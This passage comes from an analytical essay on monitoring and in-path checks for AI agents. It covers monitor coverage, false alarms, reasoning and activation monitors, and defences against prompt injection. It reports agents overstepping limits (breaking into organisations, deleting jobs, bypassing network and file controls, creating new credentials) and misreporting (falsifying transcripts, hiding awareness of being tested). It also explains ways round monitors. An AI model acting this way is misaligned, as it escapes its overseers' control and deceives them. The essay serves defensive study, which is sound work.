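| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share sampled |
|---|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning, from common agent software | Output only | All |
| Output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| High-impact tool calls from common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% |
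| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

The "all" in the first row overstates the coverage. A monitor that reads only the output may be unable to tell sabotage from a job the user asked for, because it doesn't see the user's request. The monitor that reads both the request and the output receives roughly half of the text from common agent software.

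According to the guide, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk all happened in the traffic sampled at 0.2%. If that includes the six runs in which Claude broke into real organisations, and each run had a 0.2% chance of selection, the chance of selecting at least one was about 1.2%. If the monitor instead samples individual calls to the model, it has a 63% chance of sampling at least one call in a run of 500, but still only a 0.2% chance of sampling the one that did the damage. After finding the incidents, Anthropic expanded its offline monitoring to cover most other internal use of its frontier agents.

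Blockchain News reports that OpenAI's monitoring covered more than 99.9% of traffic in March, with the rest in custom or local setups. That figure was for coding agents in standard internal deployments and didn't include research evaluations such as the one behind the attack on Hugging Face. A coverage figure is useful only if the company also lists what it counted as traffic.

The agents outside a monitor's coverage may also be the riskier ones. In one case from Anthropic's report, an employee whose AI use was neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions that nobody had revisited, the agent started sub-agents with permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. People noticed because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own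 jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

A safeguard can also be off unnoticed for a long time. Between May 2025 and April 2026, about 133 million exchanges with the outside contractors who rate Claude's answers ran without the classifiers that block dangerous biological content. The setting that disabled the classifiers also disabled the logging of their flags, so the traffic they would have flagged never reached review. A company counting flags during those eleven months would have found none and could have taken that as reassurance. Anthropic later reviewed the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse.

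### Tests with synthetic attacks

Companies have few confirmed cases of a model deliberately sabotaging their work, so they can't measure a monitor's detection rate on real ones. Instead, they write synthetic attacks, transcripts containing the kind of harm the monitor should catch, and count how many it flags. OpenAI also tests its monitors on recorded incidents.

GovAI concluded that outsiders can't judge how effective the monitoring is from what the two companies publish about these tests. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how many of those attacks the later filters pass on to a human reviewer. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently reported, which may only mean that it catches the cases people would notice anyway. Suppose 100 sessions were harmful and employees reported the ten most blatant. A monitor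 that flagged only those ten would have a perfect score on OpenAI's measure while detecting 10% of the harmful sessions.

An illustrative calculation shows why the missing figures matter. Suppose that monitors read 99% of transcripts, flag 90% of the attacks they read, and that 80% of the flagged attacks survive the filters. Reviewers then escalate 90% of the attacks that reach them:

0.99 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.90 ≈ 0.64

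The pipeline catches about 64% of attacks, even though each stage has a success rate of at least 80%. An outsider who knew only the 90% flag rate would think it worked much better. If coverage fell to 25%, the figure for high-impact tool calls in Anthropic's table, and the other rates stayed the same, the pipeline would catch about 16% of attacks.

Multiplying the rates works only if each one is measured on the attacks that reach that stage. A company that tests its reviewers on blatant examples will overstate their catch rate, because reviewers mostly need to judge doubtful cases. If an agent attacks three times instead of once and the pipeline's misses are independent, the chance of catching at least one attack rises from 64% to 95%. But if the monitor misses the first attack because it doesn't recognise that type, it will probably miss the next two as well.

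None of these rates involves time. The 64% includes attacks that reviewers recognise a week after the agent has emailed the customer records.

GovAI asks companies to do five things:

1. Report the fraction of model outputs they monitor, for each type of deployment.
2. Report the fraction of synthetic attacks that the pipeline sends to human review.
3. Report the fraction of those that reviewers escalate.
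4. Report the time between an attack and its detection.
5. Make synthetic attacks resemble the attacks a real misaligned model might carry out.

Anthropic's table largely satisfies the first request. The fifth is the hardest to satisfy, and the second and third figures mean little without it. If the attack writers think of the same attacks as the monitor's designers, the monitor will do well on the test regardless of how well it would work in practice.

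Independent testers can look for failures that the company didn't imagine. A METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat Anthropic's monitoring in February and March 2026 and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has fixed. Anthropic also acknowledges that there are simple ways to disable the system, but withholds the details from its public report. For the pilot assessment in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information about how they monitored their internal agents.

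monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, propose making such access routine. Evaluators would work inside a developer and test specific claims, including that monitors cover every internal deployment, that they would detect agents running out of the company's control, and that the monitors themselves deserve trust. The last claim needs testing because developers often build monitors from their own internal models, so the agent and its monitor may share a fault. A wider field of research studies how to get useful work from models that may be untrustworthy while limiting the harm they can do.

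Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the company publish more metrics, including how well it can oversee agents' actions and intervene in them. It also says Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators the same access as its own risk assessors.

### Why most alerts are false

Even a good monitor will mostly raise false alarms if harmful runs are rare. Stefan Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection in 2000, using Bayes' theorem. Let *p* be the fraction of transcripts that are harmful, *d* the fraction of harmful ones that the monitor flags, and *f* the fraction of harmless ones that it flags by mistake. Then

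share of alerts that are true = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Suppose a company produces a million transcripts a week, ten of them harmful, and its monitor flags 90% of harmful transcripts and 0.1% of harmless ones. Reviewers receive nine true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one alert in 100 is true. Raising the detection rate to 100% would add only one true alert and barely change that proportion. If the monitor instead flagged only one in 100,000 harmless transcripts, there would be about ten false alerts, and nearly half of all alerts would be true. The false-alarm rate is therefore the limiting factor in the monitor's usefulness, as Axelsson concluded for intrusion detectors.

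This is why companies put filters between the monitor and the reviewers. If a filter discards 99% of the false alerts and keeps 80% of the true ones, reviewers receive about 17 transcripts a week instead of 1,009, few enough to read carefully, and about seven of them are real attacks. The filter also discards the other two real attacks, which nobody will read unless the company audits its discards. Anthropic's 50 runs a week is similarly manageable, but a low number can come from a precise filter or from one that discards too much.

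Reviewers who see mostly false alerts also come to expect them. This may partly explain why OpenAI's staff let the run continue in June after a correct alert.

Real attacks may be much rarer than ten in a million. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a much wider search that Anthropic ran after its first review of cybersecurity evaluations. The search brought the total to four incidents in which Claude had reached real systems, or about one for every 120 million transcripts. A monitor that wrongly flagged one in a million harmless transcripts would have produced about 480 false alerts.

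*The AI Agent Security Review That Had to Grow 3,400 Times* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that the fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which collected credentials from other organisations' systems in January. The first review missed this incident, so there could be more than the four found. The Next Web points out that a company's legal duty to report an incident begins when it learns of it, so a company that searches less has fewer incidents to report.

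After-the-fact review can partly make up for this by combining many weak signals. Anthropic says it has seen attackers use a customer's compromised account or key against that customer. It says it caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests over time, because no single request would have justified an alert.

### What a model's reasoning adds

Reading a model's reasoning can reduce both kinds of error, because it can distinguish an agent carrying out a cybersecurity test from one that knows it is attacking a real company. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers from several organisations, argues that models that reason in human language may reveal an intention to misbehave, which gives AI safety an unusual opportunity. It adds that the method misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile, and recommends that developers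 consider how their decisions affect it.

The method works best if the model can't solve hard problems without writing out its thinking and can't easily control what it writes. In March 2026, the second condition seemed to hold. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reports that frontier models had little control over their written reasoning, which OpenAI found reassuring.

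Eight months later, OpenAI was less optimistic. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that both conditions can weaken as models are developed. Models that are better at predicting text are also better at solving problems without written reasoning, and some changes to their architecture also improve this ability. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, can give it more control over its reasoning, as can training on other models' text. The researchers call these measurements imperfect proxies for how easy a model is to monitor, but they expect reasoning to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent. Developers are unlikely to give up better prediction or reinforcement learning to prevent this, since both are central to making models more capable.

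Newer models already show some of the decline. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that, in AISI's pre-release tests, many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI's researchers expected.

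A model that can reason silently may not do so when it misbehaves. The agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote openly about cheating. OpenAI claims its current monitoring would have caught them early, but GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models involved, so the claim is weaker evidence about what that monitoring would catch from Astra.

Training can also directly make a model's written reasoning less reliable as evidence of its behaviour. If developers reward or penalise the reasoning, the model may learn to make it more acceptable without behaving any better. Anthropic disclosed in its August report that it had exposed reasoning to this kind of grading pressure, and *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, describes "quite a lot" of it. When Anthropic later added a monitoring classifier to its training environments, it modified the classifier to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it.

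### Reading internal activity

If models write down less of their thinking, a monitor can try to read it from their activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. A classifier called a probe can detect a feature its designers chose in advance, such as signs of deception. In the office-task experiments by Fayyazi and colleagues, a probe detected upcoming false reports much better than a model reading the reasoning did.

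A newer method produces sentences instead of a score. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) use two copies of a model. The first turns an activation into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The two are trained together on how closely the rebuilt activation matches the original, so the first has to put useful information into its text.

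When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions showed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Other methods confirmed these findings. A monitor that reads only transcripts could miss such a belief, and so miss that the model might behave differently outside a test.

Training rewards descriptions that help rebuild the activation, but doesn't directly reward accuracy. The researchers found that descriptions became more informative as training went on, but they could still contain mistakes that barely affect the reconstruction. An auditor can check a suspicious description with another method, but a monitor that reads millions of transcripts can't do this for each one. When attacks are rare, false alerts from even occasional mistakes would far outnumber the true ones.

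Anthropic already builds production monitors on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey writes that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

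## Does a check inside the execution path solve the problem?

Suppose the shop requires approval before each refund instead of reviewing refunds afterwards. This check can stop wrongful refunds, including the first. It solves the problem only if every refund reaches the check and the check can tell wrongful refunds from proper ones.

Security engineers have worked on both conditions for more than fifty years. In a 1972 planning study for the US Air Force, James Anderson described the reference monitor, a mechanism that validates every access to a resource. As Narisetty and colleagues summarise it, the monitor must be always invoked, tamper-proof, and small enough to verify. In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published a list of design principles that includes complete mediation (checking every access to every object), least privilege (giving a program only the permissions its task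 needs), and fail-safe defaults (refusing anything not explicitly allowed).

Complete mediation is a demanding standard because it requires a check on every route. If the shop checks 99 of the 100 routes to its payment service, an agent looking for a way around the checks can bypass them by finding the remaining route.

### From request to refusal

Suppose a ticket about a late parcel contains hidden instructions, and the hijacked model requests a $400 refund to a stranger's account. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a checking procedure that the shop could use:

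1. The harness sends the request to the check instead of the payment service. The request consists of a tool name and its arguments, here an account and an amount.
2. The check selects the rules that apply to the refund tool.
3. It tries the "forbid" rules first. The shop's only one bans refunds above $500, so it does not apply.
4. It then tries the "allow" rules. The only one permits refunds of up to $50 to the customer who filed the ticket. The request has the wrong account and the wrong amount.
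5. Since no rule allows the request, the check refuses it.
6. The model receives an error message in place of a result, and can go on to answer the question about the parcel.

The payment service never receives the request. No language model takes part in these steps, so persuasive text in the ticket doesn't affect the outcome. If the attacker files the same ticket a hundred times, the check refuses the refund every time. But a wrongful refund that the rules allow will also go through every time.

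The check should look up who filed the ticket in the ticketing system. If it got the customer's identity from the model or the harness, and that component was compromised, the check could receive the stranger's account instead.

### Rules that change with the task

A fixed set of rules suits an agent with a few tools and one job, but a general assistant needs different permissions for each task, and writing a new policy by hand every time is tedious. Progent therefore has a language model write the first policy from the user's request, before the agent reads anything untrusted, and propose updates as the agent learns more.

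Injected text could mislead this model into proposing a dangerous permission. To prevent that from happening silently, Progent uses a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that the current policy allows, and A(P′) the set that the proposed one would allow. If

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

the update only removes permissions, and takes effect automatically. Any other update adds at least one permission and needs approval. In Shi and colleagues' tests, only 6% of updates did.

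The guarantee therefore depends on the approvals. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile text in a tool's results may lead Progent's updates to loosen the rules, and the solver prevents this only if someone refuses the bad updates. Shi and colleagues tested Progent without this review by approving every update automatically. On AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with injected instructions, Progent still reduced the attack success rate on GPT-4o from 39.9% to 1.0%. When a person reviewed the policies, no attack succeeded.

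Shi and colleagues also assume that the user's request is honest. At the shop, the request comes from a stranger who may want money, so the policy should come from the shop's instructions, not the ticket.

### Checking where the data came from

Progent's rules apply to what the agent requests. CaMeL and FIDES also track where the values in a request came from, which helps when a request looks normal but an attacker supplied part of it.

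*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes a design that the two systems share. The design keeps untrusted data out of the planning model's context and uses a separate model without tools to read it.

In CaMeL, the planning model turns the trusted request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program and tags each value with its origin and who may read it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that CaMeL checks the origin and context of the data involved before each tool call. At the shop, the program might extract an order number from the ticket, look up the charges and refund a duplicate. Hidden text in the ticket could corrupt the order number but could not add a step that emails another customer's details to the attacker.

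FIDES uses labels, as Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) describe in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label lists who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and its permitted readers are those allowed to read both:

readers(*x* and *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

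If Ana and the shop may read one record, and Ben and the shop may read another, only the shop may read a summary of both. FIDES can apply two rules before each tool call. A consequential action, such as a refund, may go ahead only if trusted data produced it. Information may be sent only if every recipient is permitted to read it. The second rule would stop the agent from emailing Ana's details to Ben, regardless of what a ticket contained.

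The rule about trusted data would also stop most of the support agent's ordinary work, because a model that has read a ticket has read untrusted text. FIDES avoids this by storing such text in a variable that the planning model can pass on without reading. The planning model can also ask the isolated model a question with a restricted set of answers, for example whether the ticket reports a double charge, yes or no. An attacker who controls the ticket then controls only that answer. If it is yes, the agent looks up the account in the shop's own database and refunds a duplicate charge only if it finds one there.

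In Costa and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o, 152 AgentDojo injections succeeded against a basic agent, and none succeeded against FIDES with its checks switched on. The researchers produced these counts themselves after correcting the benchmark's scoring. They did not test the yes-or-no restriction. They marked as untrusted every field that at least one of the benchmark's attacks used. The result shows that the checks work when the labels are right, but an organization has to label its data without knowing the attacks in advance.

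### An independent test of Progent

Developers of earlier defences, which tried to make the model recognise malicious text, also reported attack success rates near zero. Narisetty and colleagues report that researchers then adapted their attacks to twelve of those defences and broke most of them more than 90% of the time. They argue that defences like Progent should also be tested against adapted attacks, and they ran a small test themselves.

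The experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, both as the agent and to write Progent's policies. Averaged over three runs, Progent cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. An adapted attack, which presented the malicious action as a necessary step that someone had already authorised to get the policy-writing model to permit it, succeeded 2.6% of the time.

| Tasks | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adapted attack |
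|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Messaging | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office work | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adapted attack may have done worse because it was weak. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the milder wording also made the agent less likely to obey. They tried only one hand-written template, and they did not use automated optimisation or test an attack that stayed within the tools already permitted. They used only eight user tasks in each category and left out travel, where the small model got stuck in long loops. The office tasks don't test Progent because the agent ignored those injections even without a defence.

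Progent also made the agent less useful. The share of tasks the agent completed under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task needed about 15 times as many model calls. The researchers' company, LaunchSafe, is building tools on this kind of check and so has an interest in the approach, but the researchers openly acknowledge these limits. The test is encouraging but far too small to show that the check would stop a determined attacker.

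### Holding an effect until more evidence arrives

A check that must allow or refuse each request on arrival often has little evidence. Kairos can postpone the decision without letting the action take effect. It runs the agent in a small virtual machine, and every file change and network request must pass a monitor on the way out. A tool call and a script the agent wrote therefore reach the monitor in the same form.

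The monitor refuses an effect if a rule forbids it. It releases the effect if the values that determine it, such as the recipient, came from trusted sources and the destination is allowed to receive the data. It holds everything else. A held file change goes into a copy that only the agent can see, and a held request waits while the agent continues with a placeholder reply. Before the effect becomes irreversible, a person or a second language model decides whether to release it. If the agent needs the actual reply to a request, the decision has to come before the request is sent.

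The developers compared several defences on AgentDojo, with GPT-4.1 as the agent:

| Defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% | 59.8% |
| Progent | 11.5% | 78.2% | 57.6% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% | 40.7% |
| Kairos | 2.7% | 85.1% | 69.5% |

When the developers made Kairos refuse everything it would otherwise have held, the number of successful attacks hardly changed, but the agent completed only 42.7% of tasks when it was not under attack. The fixed policy therefore provided most of the security, and holding effects rather than refusing them preserved the agent's usefulness.

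The comparison may favour Kairos. Its developers ran each defence once, with nobody available to approve the requests that Progent and CaMeL would have referred to a person. CaMeL's developers, using a different model, reported that CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. AgentDojo's tools are simulated, so Kairos's developers connected them to the monitor through an adapter. The attack tests therefore covered the monitor's decisions but not the boundary of the virtual machine.

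An attacker who could rewrite each injection over six rounds succeeded 8.8% of the time against Kairos, compared with 52.4% against an undefended agent. The successful attacks exploited tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document, and the deciding model treated the document's instructions as the user's own. Text that the agent influences can still mislead a language model used as the check. The same applies to the reviewer that OpenAI tested on transcripts of its July incident.

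Holding requests would probably help the shop less than it helps a programmer. A coding agent can do a lot of work on a private copy of its files, which gives the monitor more evidence before it has to decide on a held request. The support agent mostly sends requests that change something elsewhere, and the Kairos prototype must settle one held request before it can deal with the next. If the agent requests a refund and then tries to send an email, the monitor has to decide on the refund with almost no new evidence.

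### Enforcement at the tool boundary

Millstone and colleagues measured the effect of a boundary between agents and their tools. They ran 3,621 trials, giving four models 71 tasks on simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, two business systems for tracking work. A trial failed if protected data reached the model, if the exact protected value appeared in its answer, or if a forbidden change went through.

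Adding the boundary to written rules in the prompt reduced the share of trials that failed from 57.6% to 0.2%. Most of the failures without the boundary involved data reaching the model. Only 5.5% of trials without it included a forbidden change, and adding it reduced that figure to zero.

The share of requests that the agents fulfilled fell from 79.1% to 60.9%. Part of this drop was intended, because 12 tasks asked for something that the policy refused or held. But even on the 54 tasks where the policy was meant to let a narrowed request through, agents with the boundary fulfilled only 71.7%. Only five tasks needed no intervention, so the study provides little evidence about how often the boundary would obstruct ordinary work.

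In a test on one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the researchers replaced the boundary with a second model that reviewed the agent's replies after its tools had run. The failure rate was 58.6% with this reviewer and zero with the boundary. The reviewer could suppress a bad reply, but by then the data had reached the model and any forbidden change had gone through. The reviewer also had no way to halt the agent, so a monitor with that ability could have done better on long tasks. The researchers work for Redpanda, which runs its own version of the boundary in production.

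### Paths around the check

These results all assume that the agent has to go through the check. In October 2026, Li and colleagues tested that assumption on three coding agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI) and found that checks often covered only one of an agent's tools.

Gemini CLI's file tool, for example, blocks writes outside the project's folder even when the user has turned off approval prompts. In all five runs with a real model, the agent used its command-line tool to write the file outside the folder anyway, and in four of them it did so after the file tool had blocked the write. The model was trying to finish its task, and nobody had told it to evade a control.

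Network access had the same gap. The web-fetching tools in Claude Code and Gemini CLI check which host the agent tries to reach, but their command-line tools do not. Codex CLI has no separate fetching tool, and its agent reached an internal host in all five runs. Gemini CLI's agent reached it once, and Claude Code's never tried. The experiments tested where the checks applied, not how often attacks succeed. Some of the gaps appeared only with the products' protections switched off.

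OpenAI's agents used a gap of this kind when they got past the company's network controls on 9 July.

Where the shop puts its refund check therefore determines which compromises the check can withstand.

| Location of the check | What it covers | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the refund tool | Refunds requested through that tool | Another tool that can reach the payment service |
| In the harness | Every tool call the harness carries out | A takeover of the harness, or a script that contacts the service itself |
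| In a gateway that holds the only payment key | Every refund that uses the key | A takeover of the gateway |
| In the payment service | Every refund, whoever requests it | A takeover of the service or its administrator's account |

The gateway has an advantage over the harness because the agent's machine no longer holds a payment key that someone could steal. Millstone and colleagues also keep credentials behind their boundary. The payment service covers the most routes but has the least information about the ticket, so the shop might set a simple spending limit there and put the more detailed rules in the gateway.

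### Harm within the rules

A check enforces rules that only approximate what the shop wants. For example, the discretionary $40 refund to an accomplice breaks no rule. Shi and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that need only the permissions the task requires. They also exclude harm done purely through the agent's words, as do CaMeL and Kairos.

The rules can still limit the loss. A cap of four $40 refunds an hour guarantees that a compromised agent gives away at most $3,840 a day, although a shop might still find that loss too large.

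The check also won't catch mistakes in its own rules or labels. Narisetty and colleagues point out that a user can paste hostile text into a trusted request, which makes the label wrong from the start. They add that the deployed form of FIDES trusts data that someone forgot to label, whereas a fail-safe default would treat it as untrusted. Software can check that a policy is consistent, but someone at the shop still has to decide whether $50 is the right limit.

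Approvals can also be too broad. In one of Dongol's examples, a user approves an agent's reply, but the approval covers the next message whatever it says. An injected message can use up the approval, and the monitor then blocks the reply the user wanted to send. The shop's staff should therefore approve "$40 to Ana for order 1043" rather than "one refund".

### Indirect leaks

A check can keep a value out of a message and still let an attacker work it out. In Millstone and colleagues' study, four answers contained a protected email address that the boundary had never let through, because the agents had inferred it from the person's name and the company's usual address format. Another agent learned about a hidden field by searching on it repeatedly and reporting how many records matched. Each answer may reveal little, but 20 independent yes-or-no answers can single out one value among about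 a million.

FIDES's guarantee covers data that passes directly into a tool call. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that someone who can see which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may still learn something from those choices. Blocking this completely would mean banning almost every visible action after the agent has read anything confidential. The guarantee doesn't cover timing either. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL's developers demonstrated two indirect leaks in their own system, one of which used error messages.

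Dongol proves that even when a user approves the exact contents of a message, an attacker who can time the agent's replies may learn whether a private value matches the approved text. This leak matters more for passwords and medical records than for refunds.

### Delay and lost usefulness

Kairos's checks add about 1.9 milliseconds to each file operation and 1.2 milliseconds to each network request, which is negligible compared with the time a model takes to respond. Its deciding model adds more overhead, raising token use by 17.7% in normal runs and 33.6% under attack. CaMeL uses nearly three times as many tokens as an ordinary agent. Requests that need a person's approval also have to wait for that person, so a customer who really was charged twice might not get a refund until Monday.

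Refusing legitimate work is a bigger problem. In Costa and colleagues' tests, a basic agent without checks completed 84% of tasks, averaged over AgentDojo's four categories, while FIDES with its checks completed 50%. FIDES did better with o1, a stronger reasoning model, so some of this loss should shrink as models improve. The rest comes from tasks that require the agent to act on untrusted text, such as a bank customer's request to pay whatever a file says.

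Open-ended tasks are harder still, because nobody can list the necessary actions in advance. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of such tasks, Progent allowed only 1.7% of attacks, but without an attack the agent completed just 6.7% of tasks, compared with 53.3% for an undefended agent. With Kairos, the same share of attacks succeeded, and the agent completed 51.7% of tasks without an attack. Under attack, it completed 37.1%, compared with 55.5% for the undefended agent. A check that stops most of the work is unlikely to last, because the people who depend on the agent will ask for the check to be switched off.

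### Compromise of the check

An attacker who cannot get past the check may try to take it over. *Kairos* guarantees that no effect escapes the monitor even if the agent is fully hostile, but it assumes that the host machine, the virtual machine's isolation and the monitor itself are sound. OpenAI's agents took over a machine on 19 July, and they could have attacked a check running on it.

Li and colleagues found weaker separation in the coding agents. With approval prompts off, all three agents could edit their own settings files, though the researchers did not show that the products would adopt the changes. Codex CLI's model-based reviewer stored its verdict in a file that the agent could write to. But when the researchers simulated broken or missing replies from the reviewing model in Codex CLI and Claude Code, both products blocked the action every time, after one to three minutes of retries.

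Anderson requires the monitor to be small enough to verify, which favours simple checks such as a spending limit, which takes a few lines of code. CaMeL's interpreter is harder to analyse, so *Operationalizing CaMeL* recommends replacing its Python with a more restricted language. Nobody can verify a language model in the same sense.

### What remains of the argument

A check inside the execution path solves the timing problem for actions that have to pass it, but does nothing about actions that avoid it. When a refund has to wait for the check's verdict, detection lag and response time don't matter, so the shop can guarantee "no refund above $50 without approval". Schneider showed that a mechanism can enforce this kind of rule if it can stop the program in time.

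A check inside the execution path reduces the problem of false records but does not remove it. An out-of-band monitor reads a copy of the request, which may differ from what ran, as in the transcripts that OpenAI's agents falsified. A gateway that forwards exactly the request it approved avoids this problem, because the payment service receives the account and amount that the gateway checked. But a compromised agent can still give a false reason for the refund, and the gateway has no more information about the customer's goods than the monitor did.

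The limit on judgement also remains, because a check can't tell identical requests apart any better than a monitor can. It may even have less evidence than a monitor that reads the log a week later, when three more refunds have gone to the same accomplice. The shop could hold every claim for damaged goods until the customer sends a photograph. That would give the check new evidence, but honest customers would have to wait, and the accomplice might break the goods deliberately and photograph them.

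## When is out-of-band monitoring still worth having?

Out-of-band monitoring is still useful against fraud that an in-path check wrongly allows, such as a run of small refunds to an accomplice. The money has already gone out, but the shop can refuse the next refund and try to recover the earlier ones.

*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that operators should treat compromise as a normal operating condition and prepare to detect and respond to it, as they already do for ordinary software. It is a position paper without measurements, but the gaps that Li and colleagues found in coding agents' checks support its premise that no defence is complete.

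### Comparing many sessions

Suppose 2% of honest orders lead to a damage claim. One claim then means very little. But an honest customer with four orders would claim on all four with probability 0.02⁴, or about one in six million, if the claims are independent. (They may not be, if the same courier throws every parcel over the fence, so staff should ask before accusing anyone.)

Attackers can also divide harmful work so that no single session looks bad. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and Santhanam, 2026) describes an attack that splits a hard cybersecurity task among several agents, none of which has enough context to reveal the purpose. A standard monitor, which scores one transcript at a time, caught this attack only a fifth as often as it caught earlier agent attacks. The paper's own monitor groups transcripts from many accounts, collects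 weak signs of misuse across them and occasionally asks a language model to judge the result. In simulated traffic it caught distributed attacks 30% earlier than standard monitors, though its advantage narrowed as the volume of harmless traffic became very large.

Reviewing all sessions together can also miss attacks that per-session checks catch. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) tested monitors on 26 multi-session attacks that an optimiser had rewritten to get past a model reading one session at a time. That model missed 12 of them, but a model reading all the sessions together missed six that the first model had flagged, because the evidence was diluted. Combining three methods caught 21. A company that adds cross-session review should therefore keep its per-session checks. *Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution* (2026) also recommends keeping them alongside its tool, which estimates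 whether separate sessions belong to one attacker.

An in-path check could also consult past sessions, but only a monitor that runs later can use sessions that took place after the agent acted.

### Delay, staff time and failure

A monitor outside the execution path can spend an hour on one suspicious session without keeping a customer waiting. This matters most for agents that talk to people in real time. In a survey reported in *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), only 14.8% of respondents with deployed agents called latency a critical problem, while 59.3% called it marginal. Most companies could therefore probably tolerate waiting a second or two for an automated check.

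Staff approval is much harder to accommodate. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) replayed 1,209 harmless benchmark runs under a policy that requires approval before any action whose effects the operator might be unable to reverse exactly. The policy would have produced 1,904 approval requests, or about 1.6 per run. If the shop's agent handled 500 tickets a day at that rate, staff would face nearly 800 requests a day. Reviewing them would take about 13 hours at a minute each, and people who approve hundreds of routine requests are unlikely to read a harmful one carefully.

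A monitor outage also disrupts customers less than an outage of the refund check. A check that is down 0.1% of the time and refuses everything while it is down blocks refunds for about 43 minutes a month. Customers notice nothing if the monitor is down for that long, and the monitor can read the backlog once it recovers. But the shop may not notice either, so the monitor should send a regular signal that it is working.

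Even a late monitor leaves evidence for an investigation. After stopping its runs in July, AISI spent hours and days reviewing all 122 of them with automated scans and expert readers. It then worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left there and to notify the users the agents had contacted. Without a record of the runs, AISI would have struggled to identify those users.

### Stopping the agent before anyone knows the cause

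After a compromise, a monitor needs both an independent record and a quick way to act. The shop could set the gateway to refuse all further calls from the agent after a severe alert. The analysis would still happen out of band, but the block has to be in the execution path because a hijacked harness may ignore a request to stop. If the monitor reads the log every 10 minutes and staff need 20 minutes to respond, an automatic halt cuts the longest delay from 30 minutes to about 10.

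The price is that false alarms now stop honest work. Let *p* be the probability that an alert is true, *L* the loss that the shop avoids by halting at once instead of investigating first, and *C* the cost of a needless halt. Halting at once is worthwhile if

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*

If a compromised agent could lose the shop $500 during an hour's investigation, and a needless halt costs $20 in delayed tickets, the shop should halt the agent whenever *p* is above about 4%. Many monitors' alerts would fall below that threshold. In the earlier example with ten harmful transcripts in a million, under 1% of alerts were true. The shop can lower the threshold by making the halt cheaper, for instance by freezing refunds and email while the agent continues to sort tickets. If that costs $4, the threshold falls to about 0.8%.

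The same reasoning applies to people. Someone on call needs authority to stop the agent before finding out what went wrong, because the investigation is the slow part. AISI did this in July, and it also disabled internal access to its most capable models before it knew how many runs were affected. It is now building monitoring that can flag or block actions during an evaluation, which moves part of its defence into the execution path.

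The halt should also cover any keys the agent has passed on. If the agent's keys expire after 15 minutes and the system that issues them stops renewing them at the halt, a thief has at most 15 minutes left, even if nobody knows about the theft. Revocation can be faster, but only if the payment service checks with the issuer that a key is still valid. A service that checks only the key's signature will accept it until it expires.

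The platform that Akidau and colleagues describe gives each agent its own credential and keeps the model providers' keys in a gateway. This should let an operator cut off one agent without replacing a key that others share, though Akidau and colleagues don't report how long that takes. The agent's credential should also not let it create new ones. Otherwise the agent could make a replacement before the original expires, as OpenAI's agents did on the package server.

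### Restoring files and memory

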